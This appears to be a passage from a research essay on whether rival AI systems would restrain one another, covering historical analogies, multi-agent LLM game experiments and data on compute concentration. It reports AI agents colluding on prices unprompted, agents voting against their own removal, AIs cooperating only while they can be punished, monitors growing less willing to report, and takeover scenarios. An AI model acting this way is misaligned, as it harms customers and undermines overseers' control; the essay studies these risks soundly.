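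Without Hiroshima, governments might not have had the chance to negotiate. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* says governments seriously consider proposals that would normally look naive when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and there is a sense of crisis in international affairs. It adds that everyone had seen what atomic bombs did to cities, but a future technology may not cause such visible harm before governments have to decide how to control it.

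Nuclear weapons and AI differ in ways that affect how long a lead lasts. AI may help to design its successors, which a bomb can't do, and this could prolong a lead. But a thief could shorten the lead by copying a trained model, and nobody can steal a plutonium factory that way. A dominant AI developer could also use its advantage in small steps, by winning contracts, breaking into computers or influencing officials. The United States had no comparable way to use an atomic bomb a little at a time.

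### How slowly electricity became military power

The bomb may also be a misleading comparison because it was a narrow technology with one military use. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) instead compares AI with electricity. It treats both as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, find many different uses and need changes in other technologies before they deliver most of their benefits.

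Factories show why this takes time. A steam-powered factory had one central engine that drove its machines through shafts and belts. Owners who simply replaced the engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came when they rebuilt the whole system so that each machine had its own motor, which also required better machine tools and better ways of storing electricity.

Armed forces went through a similar process. Inventors produced a practical dynamo in 1871 and a steam turbine generator in 1884. Electricity played a notable part in the First World War, and armies and navies found more uses for it over the next two decades, including radio, searchlights, submarine engines and gun-aiming systems. Electricity also made factories more productive, so countries could build more weapons of every kind.

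Ding and Dafoe argue that the countries with the strongest civilian electrical industries gained the most. In 1904, Russia's military was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but the country lacked the engineers, factories and power stations to build on this. It didn't reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. To check that Russia wasn't slow to adopt every new technology, they also examine how well it kept pace with Britain in submarines, which are not a general-purpose technology.

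If AI spreads in the same way, a developer with a much better new model will not immediately be able to turn it into a better army for itself or its government. Rivals and regulators would have years to respond, but weaker powers might not catch up in that time. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a slow spread favours whoever has the broadest industrial base, whereas earlier writers had expected general-purpose technologies to spread quickly and narrow the gap between leaders and laggards. Their conclusion fits Davidson's view that a large economy, rather than a single company, is most likely to pull away.

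Electricity could not redesign factories or train electricians, but AI might do the equivalent, and a company can send new software to a million machines overnight. The comparison is therefore most convincing for uses that depend on factories, power lines and weapons, and least convincing for hacking or propaganda. Two countries are also a small sample for drawing a general law.

### Rival armed forces

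In the cases so far, restraint came from outside the country or company that had power. Rulers also worry about force within their own state, because an army strong enough to defend them can also depose them. Many respond by counterbalancing, which means dividing armed force among bodies that can check one another. They might create a presidential guard, a militia or a militarised police force that doesn't take orders from the army. Omohundro's proposal that AIs should police each other follows the same logic.

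The political scientist Erica De Bruin has tested how well counterbalancing works. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) describes her dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. She compiled it from more than 2,200 sources, including government documents, media reports and memoirs by coup participants (*6+1 Questions*, 2021). For each force, she recorded who supervised it, its personnel and equipment, and where it was stationed. This let her identify the forces that could serve as a counterweight. She told Hamilton College that such a force has to report to the government separately from the military and have access to the places that plotters would try to seize.

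She then used statistical analysis to answer two questions, with country cases to examine the reasons:

- **Do coup attempts fail more often?** Yes. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, but the share is lower when the ruler has counterbalanced the army.
- **Do soldiers make fewer attempts?** No. Existing counterweights don't deter attempts, and creating a new one is followed by a statistically significant increase in the risk of an attempt in the next year.

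The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, explains the first finding. De Bruin examined 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed. She had expected rival forces to make it harder for plotters to coordinate, since their commanders rarely meet. More often, the rival force resisted because it expected the new rulers to disband or demote it, and the plotters could not convincingly promise otherwise. She also found only a weak link between army strength and coup success, so army strength is less likely to explain her result.

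The second finding arises because officers resent losing money and status to a new force and have a reason to strike before it is ready. The Page 99 Test (2020), which discusses a page from the book, gives Ghana as an example. President Kwame Nkrumah had created a presidential guard, and in February 1966, while he was abroad, army and police officers sent troops to the capital, seized the palace and the radio station, and removed him.

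Whether a new guard makes a ruler safer depends on how it changes both the chance of a coup attempt and the chance that an attempt succeeds. In an invented example, a ruler normally faces a 4% chance of an attempt each year, and 50% of attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of losing power is 2%. If a new guard cuts the success rate to 25% but raises the chance of an attempt to 10% in the first year, his risk that year rises to 2.5%. If the chance of an attempt then returns to 4%, his risk falls to 1%. A check can therefore be dangerous to introduce even if it works well once it is in place.

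The type of force a government creates may affect its risk of a coup. Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and avoided successful coups, while Ghana's government fell after creating a presidential guard and Mali's fell after creating a popular militia. Across the whole dataset, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, but new presidential guards and militarised police had no significant link to attempts. Ghana doesn't fit this wider pattern well.

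Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Rulers might create new forces because they already expect a coup, and De Bruin acknowledges her data can't rule this out. Sudduth gives some reason to doubt that explanation in *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival*, where she argues that leaders become less likely to take such measures as the risk of a coup rises. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) also starts from the danger that the army will retaliate, and treats timing as essential to success.

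Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book and has studied coups, remained unimpressed by how well counterbalancing prevents them. He wanted to see whether her result about coup success would hold if measured differently. De Bruin herself calls the strategy risky, partly because armed counterweights make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war.

A less familiar lesson for AI is that introducing a rival may provoke the dominant party to act first. If one developer's AI ran most of a country's infrastructure and the government funded a second system to check it, the first AI or its developer might act before the second was ready. The second AI would also need its own reason to resist the first. A presidential guard fights coup plotters because its members expect to lose their jobs under them. AIs with no interest in their own survival would have no such reason, and two copies of one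 model might let either copy win.

De Bruin limits her claims to traditional military coups in countries without strong norms against them. She excludes cases where a sitting leader seizes more power, which may be the closer parallel to a developer or president who misuses an obedient AI. A ruler can also appoint the commanders of every rival force, so those forces may not restrain him even if they restrain one another.

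### Merchants who could withhold their trade

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, ask how medieval merchants traded safely in foreign ports when they had no army to check the ruler. They combine historical evidence with a model of repeated dealings and conclude that merchant guilds allowed trade to expand by protecting merchants. Avner Greif's chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* sets out the argument in more detail.

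Merchants trading abroad faced real danger. In the English port of Boston, a quarrel over an unpaid loan in about 1241 led local merchants to beat and rob the Flemish traders. Mobs and rivals attacked the Italian quarters of Constantinople in 1162, 1171 and 1182. This hurt rulers too. Edward I complained in 1283 that many merchants were avoiding England because their property wasn't safe there.

A merchant robbed by a ruler could refuse to return, but this threat was weak in a busy port. Suppose the ruler can seize goods worth 50 from any visitor. When the port is quiet, each merchant's future taxes are worth 80 to him, so he loses by robbing one. Each additional merchant adds less, and in a busy port one more merchant's future taxes may be worth only 2. The ruler then gains 48 by robbing him. If he robs ten such merchants and only those ten leave, he still gains far more than he loses. But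 if all 200 merchants leave, and their future taxes are worth 8,000, he loses far more than he stole.

Merchants sometimes restrained rulers by trading elsewhere. In about 1050, the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged a group of Jewish merchants, the Maghribi traders, a tariff of 10% instead of the 5% that Islamic law allowed. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he removed the extra charge.

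A boycott of this kind is hard to sustain. News travelled slowly, and merchants could disagree about whether a ruler had broken an agreement. A ruler could also single out one group and leave the others alone. Most awkwardly, a boycott tempts merchants to break it. Once the port is nearly empty, the next merchant's taxes are worth 80 to the ruler again, which gives the ruler a strong reason to treat him well. That merchant can then trade there safely and face few competitors.

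Greif and his co-authors therefore think the merchants needed an organisation that could announce a boycott and punish members who ignored it. The Hanseatic League, a network of German trading towns, did this in 1358, when it cut off trade with Flanders and threatened to permanently expel any town that disobeyed. The Flemish gave way two years later. Harbord and von der Fehr dispute part of this explanation in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (2011). In their version of the model, guilds had to be able to restrict their membership but didn't need to police their members.

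Many economic historians see guilds mainly as a way for merchants to win privileges and redistribute profits. Greif replies that powerful rulers were unlikely to help set up guilds whose only purpose was to bargain against them. Both accounts could be partly right. A guild strong enough to stop a ruler from stealing from its members was probably also strong enough to keep out competitors, and the ruler could still steal from merchants outside it.

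This is the closest historical match to Thompson's model in which people flee from one AI to another, and it shows a gap in the model, which treats the people as a single party who all leave together. If each customer of a powerful AI decides alone, the AI can mistreat them one at a time, because losing any one of them barely hurts it. Weingast's later work on citizens who police their rulers relies on the same point about coordination.

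But the merchants had advantages that people might lack. They were based outside the ruler's territory, where he couldn't arrest their leaders or read their letters. The Maghribi traders could go to Tunisia instead. The ruler needed their taxes and their goods, which he could not make himself. An AI that talked to every customer separately could find out who was wavering and offer each a private deal to stay.

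### How people choose their examples

The number of rivals explains little in these cases. Mexico and India both contained many independent powers, and the newcomers used them against each other. The merchants were just as numerous, but they had a common enemy, a way to act together and something the ruler wanted. Parliament was organised and had power over the Company. These cases suggest that having several AI developers would help if they or their customers could agree on what counted as misconduct and respond to it together.

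Every dominant party in these cases depended on other people. Cortés needed native soldiers, the Company needed Indian troops and British loans, and American leaders needed voters. The cases therefore can't show how a party would behave if it needed nobody.

Case selection is a further problem because people who choose an analogy usually have a view already. Kokotajlo, who was looking for precedents for takeover by a small force, anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. He replied that three such conquests within a few decades, all by men from one corner of Europe, were unlikely to be a coincidence. He had found the third by guessing that another existed and looking for it. He also thought the conquistadors had not failed very often.

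Small forces have also failed to conquer large societies, but few people cite those failures as precedents. Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have survived. Another reader of Kokotajlo's essay mentioned Japan, which faced far better-armed Western powers in the 1850s and modernised fast enough to keep its independence. These two cases could be a starting point for arguing that small forces rarely take over large societies.

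Researchers can make the same mistake with much larger samples. De Bruin notes that many earlier studies of counterbalancing looked at rulers who had divided their forces and stayed in power, which made it hard to know whether dividing them had helped. Ding and Dafoe mention a review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, that leaves out electricity, so anyone who generalised from it would expect new technologies to work like new weapons.

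Writers have used even a single case, the 1946 Baruch Plan, for several purposes. In 1972, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented the plan's failure as a lesson for the next round of arms talks with the Soviet Union. Williams returned to it in 2005 because of the spread of nuclear weapons, and ControlAI now uses it to argue for a different kind of AI treaty. The facts of the case are compatible with all of these uses, and with the opposite conclusion that countries will never accept such a treaty.

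The conquest of Mexico shows that a few hundred outsiders can end up ruling an empire, whatever mixture of steel, smallpox and Tlaxcalan soldiers made it happen. One example is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, but estimating how often such attempts succeed would require listing the failures too, as De Bruin did for coups.

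## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can put AI agents in the same situation dozens of times and change one rule at a time. This is impossible with historical cases, since nobody can rerun the conquest of Mexico without smallpox. Most of these experiments use games that economists designed for people. The players are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which receive the rules and past moves as text and reply with their next move.

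### Sharing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a widely used game. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, but if each takes 15, the remaining 25 grow to only 50. Two other versions replace the lake, one with a pasture and the other with a river.

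Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs of each version. Many models ruined the resource in the first month. The most successful, GPT-4o, sustained it for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Agents overused the resource less when they could talk to each other, and they also did better when their instructions included what would happen if everyone took too much.

The researchers then gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a norm before adding a selfish newcomer. The resource now lasted in only 5 of 15 runs. In one of the better runs, the original agents talked the newcomer into taking less, but they had no way to fine or expel it. GovSim also provides little evidence about rival developers because, as the *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) notes, all five agents are instances of the same model.

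In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents make laws. They wrote each law as a short computer program and voted on it, and the software enforced whatever passed. Rehm used eight newer models from four developers, with 40 runs per condition. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%. This difference could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons Rehm made.

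In the harshest version, the lake could eventually feed only four of the five agents, and lawmaking raised that share only from 0% to 2.5%. The agents often proposed expelling someone but almost never agreed to it. In a separate test, Rehm had the agents vote on a fixed law. It won 8% of votes when the ballot named the agent who would have to leave immediately, and 55% when the removal would come only in a later crisis. One model voted for its own bills 85% of the time when they would remove another agent and 3% of the time when they would remove the model itself. Giving the group a reserve at the start worked better, and most of the groups it saved kept all five members.

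Agents in Rehm's game could face expulsion without misbehaving, so we can't tell from these votes whether agents would expel a thief. But the votes suggest that laws work best among AIs when they give up little by obeying.

### Paying to punish

Punishing others usually means giving something up, so each agent would prefer that another do it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would punish anyway. Seven agents played 15 rounds, and most models played five such games. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and could put some into a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. With all seven in one group, an agent got back about 0.23 of each token it contributed, so it earned the most when it contributed nothing and the others contributed everything.

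Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the first, it could spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one. The results below include the human experiment on which the researchers based their game:

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
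| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | over 99% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did but hardly punished anyone. That worked in a group with no determined cheat. It gives less support to Grace's argument that a majority will side with whoever is under attack, because that requires members who will accept losses to fight the attacker.

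AI agents can also punish the wrong players. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a similar four-player game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The option to punish raises people's contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered contributions in all six models, by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens. Three of the models punished generous players more than stingy ones, although the largest model tended to punish the stingy ones. These are small, fairly old models, and the paper is a working draft.

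### Does reasoning make agents selfish?

The bottom two models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' finding that non-reasoning models contributed 69–94% of their tokens, compared with 27–63% for reasoning models. An o1-mini agent correctly explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

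Later experiments weaken the case that reasoning makes models less cooperative. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instructed six models to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. When the models met only once, the recent ones almost always chose the selfish move, whether or not they reasoned first. But in *The Memory Curse* (2026), three models with reasoning switched off cooperated in practically every round of the prisoner's dilemma. The cooperation rate of a fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, fell from 99% to 25% as the history it could see grew from one round to 80.

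Reasoning can also help. In Rehm's harshest fishery, it raised the survival rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, always by reducing the number of members. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compares non-reasoning models with three reasoning models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2). The reasoning models behaved more alike and gave more weight to their partner's strategy. When cooperation was best for each player, they always cooperated. Reasoning may make agents more responsive to incentives, which would make the rules of the game matter more.

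Tewolde and colleagues tested this by changing the rules. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average:

| Rule | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|
| One meeting, no added rule | 7% |
| New partner each round, whose past moves are visible | 23–32% |
| Same partner for many rounds | 59% |
| A mediator that plays on behalf of those who delegate to it | 70% |
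| Binding contracts | 80% |

A contract works by changing the payoff for acting selfishly. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating.

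Reputation was surprisingly bad at encouraging cooperation. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. In a market where agents can change their names, as Gatta and colleagues imagine, this would give even an honest agent a reason to start again under a new name.

These results give some support to Salib and Goldstein's case for giving AIs enforceable contracts. But contracts and mediators would also help AIs keep an agreement among themselves that harms people.

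### Agents that fix prices

Cooperation between agents protects the resource in the fishery, but it can hurt customers when the agents are sellers. Suppose two AI agents sell the same service, which costs each of them 4 per customer to provide, and 100 customers will each pay up to 10. If both charge 10, each serves 50 customers and earns 300. An agent that cuts its price to 9 wins all the customers and earns 500. If its rival then retaliates and both end up charging 5, each earns only 50 per period from then on.

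This is Thompson's inequality again, with S = 500, T = 300 and s = 50. An agent keeps its price at 10 if its discount factor is at least 200/450, or about 0.44. Patience, which stops an AI from robbing people of everything in Thompson's model, here stops it from competing. A rival restrains a seller only if it would rather take the seller's customers than share them, and when both charge the same price, customers gain nothing by switching.

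In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in markets with few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level on their own. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions substantially changed how high prices went. Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about starting a price war, and found similar results in auctions.

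*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) connects this work to earlier research in which much simpler learning programs learned to overcharge in simulated markets. Agents can also avoid competing without matching each other's prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided up the market by choosing how much of each to supply.

Rules with penalties can reduce this collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested public "governance graphs" in similar markets, where sellers choose quantities. One program monitors the market for signs of collusion, and another imposes penalties that increase with repeated offences. The trial used six combinations of models, with 90 runs under each set of rules. On a scale where levels 3 and 4 are severe, average collusion fell from 3.10 with no governance to 1.82 with the governance graphs. It was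 3.02 under a "Constitutional" condition that lacked this enforcement system, so the improvement seems to have come from the monitoring and penalties. Some collusion remained, and in runs with at least one penalty, the first took effect around the fifth round on average.

The families with the riverside farmland could hire one of nine rival systems to expose a forged deed. If the nine had learned not to interfere with each other's business, each might refuse the work or charge more than the families could pay. This could happen without anyone planning it, and there might be no messages between the systems for an investigator to find.

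### Whether rivals make the same mistakes

An AI system trained to expose a rival's forgeries must still be able to detect them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, which suggests that as AIs improve, their remaining mistakes become more alike.

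*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is only approximate, because that range comes from other research and because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction.

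Suppose one AI gets 10% of land records wrong, and a second AI, which checks its work, would get 10% wrong on its own. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of records. If the failures have a correlation of 0.2, both fail on about 3%. At 0.77, both fail on about 8%, so the second AI catches only about a fifth of the first one's mistakes. The correlation between forecasting errors may not carry over to checking, and a model that looks for errors may spot one it would have made itself. Still, buying a checker from a different developer probably provides much less protection than it would if the two AIs failed independently.

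Models that make the same mistakes may still have different goals. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. The models differed little in how well they coordinated or competed, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which developer made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or whether it was a reasoning model.

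Monitoring other AIs requires both skill and willingness. Rival models seem to have similar blind spots, but they may differ in their willingness to report what they find. That willingness can also change with an update. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% with Google's models. A government that approved one model as a monitor would need to test its replacement. If monitors became less willing to report violations, it would be easier to reach Mohseni's tipping point, beyond which misaligned AIs take over.

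### Whether cooperation has to be trained

The differences between developers fit the argument of *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a 2026 position paper. It criticises developers for training and testing AI as if the rest of the world wouldn't react. In its opening example, competing AI systems make false restaurant bookings to guarantee their own users a table, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Every system does its job well, but on a Friday evening tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants while hundreds of people can't get in.

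On this view, more capability doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. The more aggressively an AI exploits a pattern in past behaviour, the sooner others change that behaviour. A superintelligence would struggle to predict their reactions, because there would be no past data on a world that contained it and people could also react to its predictions. This argument is more convincing for an AI among equals than for a dominant one, which could take away people's means of reacting instead of predicting their reactions.

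One of the three objections the paper answers is that a single well-aligned AI would be safer than many AIs that might race, collude or get stuck. The paper replies that even a single AI has to deal with people and institutions that adapt to it. That is true, but it doesn't show that adding more AIs would make the problem easier.

Another objection is that competition will produce cooperation without special training, because uncooperative systems will lose out. According to the paper, this requires repeated dealings between identifiable partners, a way to punish cheats, and enough time before the damage accumulates. AI developers can retrain a system or release it through a shell that hides who is responsible.

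The results from Tewolde and colleagues support both sides. They simulated users switching to whichever models scored best. This competition favoured cooperation when agents kept the same partner, raising the share of the possible gain they achieved from 59% to 99%. With no added rule, the share fell from 7% to 2%. Competition thus seems to strengthen whatever behaviour the rules already reward.

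The last objection is that AI has not yet caused a catastrophic failure of coordination. The paper points to smaller harms, such as political polarisation and the sudden stock market fall known as the Flash Crash, and warns that a technology may be too entrenched to correct once its harm is undeniable. These examples show that automated systems can interact badly, but they are weaker evidence about superintelligence because people could still switch off a trading program.

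Capability alone doesn't produce cooperation, but special training may not be the only remedy. Tewolde's models cooperated under contracts out of self-interest, and Tewolde argues that developers should design institutions as well as agents. But agents that cooperate only because of incentives may stop when the incentives end. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when no punishment could follow. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a value for this model, but can't rule out that it failed to reason about the ending. Christiano feared AIs that cooperate only while they can be punished, because they would stop obeying once nobody could enforce the rules.

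### How far the games carry over

The results depend heavily on wording. Rehm's agents accepted their own removal 2.5% of the time under one set of instructions and 91% of the time under another that differed by a single sentence. Models' training data also includes a lot about the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why models handle that game best. Most of Affonso's strongest models played each fixed opponent only once per game, and he cautions that nobody has established whether they would behave the same way in ordinary conversation with real money at stake. According to *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), behaviour in such games predicts how well teams of models perform on scientific work, but working well with colleagues is a different skill from stopping one who breaks the rules.

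The worrying results of the pricing experiments apply better to the real world than the reassuring results of the sanction experiments. The pricing agents colluded without being told to, and real sellers could give agents the same job. In the sanction experiments, the successful penalties came from software that the agents had no way to attack. They couldn't disable the monitor, bribe its operator or hide their sales. We would learn more about powerful AI from a trial that allowed such attempts.

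Researchers could test more directly whether AIs would restrain one another on people's behalf by letting the price-fixing agents report one another to their customers for a reward. Davidson's hope that one misaligned AI would betray the rest depends on such an offer. Researchers could vary the size of the reward, how easily customers could check the accusation, and whether the agents came from one developer or several.

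## How AI development is actually distributed

Researchers can choose how many developers supply the agents in an experiment, but the number in the real world depends on what we count. At least three companies sell AI systems of nearly equal ability, but two of the leading developers rent their chips from larger companies, and all developers rely on the same few chip makers. Developers also keep some of their best models private, which makes any count uncertain.

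### Who has the best model

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and became the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks.

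The leading developer changed less often than every seven weeks, because a new leading model often came from the same developer as the last one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. OpenAI therefore held first place for 194 days in a row.

Some changes in the lead are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a new lead, and it recalculates old scores as it adds tests. In the data it used in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at 155.9. In the June data, Gemini scored 155.1 and Codex still scored 155.9, so Google no longer counted as having taken the lead.

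The following table gives the June scores of a recent model from each of nine developers. The last column is the time between that model's release and the release of the first model that scored higher.

| Developer | Model (2026 release) | Score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 161.3 | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 161.0 | 7 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 155.1 | 2 weeks |
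| Meta | Muse Spark (April) | 154.6 | 4 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max (May) | 153.2 | 6 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (June) | 152.7 | 7 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 (April) | 151.4 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April) | 149.7 | At least 8 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta (April) | 148.9 | At least 8 months |

Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the order in the lower half could easily be different. Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are Chinese, and their lags are close to the seven-month average Epoch AI found for Chinese models since 2023. That gap ranged from four to fourteen months, and every model that led the index in those years was American. The French developer Mistral is harder to rank because the data list its Medium model of August 2025 without a score.

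Google has since caught up with the other two leaders. The October 23 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, lists Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The top score rose by about 1.3 points a month between August 2025 and April 2026, so the three-point gap equals a little over two months of progress at that rate. The gap is also no larger than the change in Astra's own score, which Epoch AI first published as 166.

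A single score hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that in September, Astra led in mathematics with 170 but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

The contest continued in November, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days of each other, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Anthropic charged a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor. Falling prices don't prove competition, since costs are falling too, but a company whose customers couldn't leave would have less reason to pass the savings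 on.

### How far behind the free models are

Open-weight models set a minimum level of AI capability that no company can withdraw. Epoch AI found that from January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight model trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The average had been three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which no closed model was significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The 2026 average rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the closed model it is catching up with.

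The true gap is probably larger. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to public tests, and the models do worse on tests whose questions are private. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because some of the outside companies that run open-weight models during private tests run them badly.

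The gap matters most where a defender has to match an attacker. On a cybersecurity version of the index, the best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, while Opus 5.5 and Astra both scored 171. Mantell and Stewart estimate this lag at six to seven months, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests. A town that used a free open-weight model to protect its land registry in October would have had the capabilities that the leading companies were selling in the spring.

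### Who uses the chips

Computing power is easier to compare than ability because we can measure it in a common unit, the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The table shows how much each of five leading developers used at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
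|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |

The last column gives the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration. It is the sum of the firms' squared market shares. A monopoly has an index of 1² = 1, and ten equal firms have an index of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Squaring the shares gives large firms more weight, so a market with one dominant firm and nine small ones has a much higher index than a market with ten equal firms.

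The index for these five developers is 0.222. Five equal firms would have an index of 0.200, so the computing power is spread fairly evenly among them. The estimates are rough, particularly for DeepMind, which could have used anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. If DeepMind used 2.5 million and the other estimates stayed the same, the index would be 0.245.

The result depends much more on which firms we include. Epoch AI roughly guesses that about 16 million H100 equivalents were operating worldwide at the time. The five developers used 38% of that. Measured against the world total, their squared shares add up to 0.03, and the index would stay near that level if the remaining users were all small. But companies use much of the remaining computing power to recommend videos, place advertisements or serve ordinary cloud customers. This computing power restrains a leading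 developer only if someone can quickly put it to a different use.

If a merger gave Anthropic all of SpaceXAI's computing power, Anthropic's share would rise to 29.5% and the index to 0.261. Part of this shift has begun without a merger, because SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Keeping up with the leading AI developers is becoming more expensive. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is about three times its 2025 spending and more than most newcomers could raise.

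### Who owns the chips

Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than the table suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025, and Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Google therefore rents chips to one of its closest rivals. While this arrangement lasts, it helps keep several developers near the frontier, but a few suppliers could force one of them out by refusing to rent it chips. Mohseni attributes this kind of leverage to whoever controls a scarce input.

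The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it needs chip-printing machines that only ASML makes. A war, an earthquake or an export ban could therefore slow every developer at once, leaving the gaps between them much the same unless one had a stockpile or its own supply. Buyers also have some power, because four or five customers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

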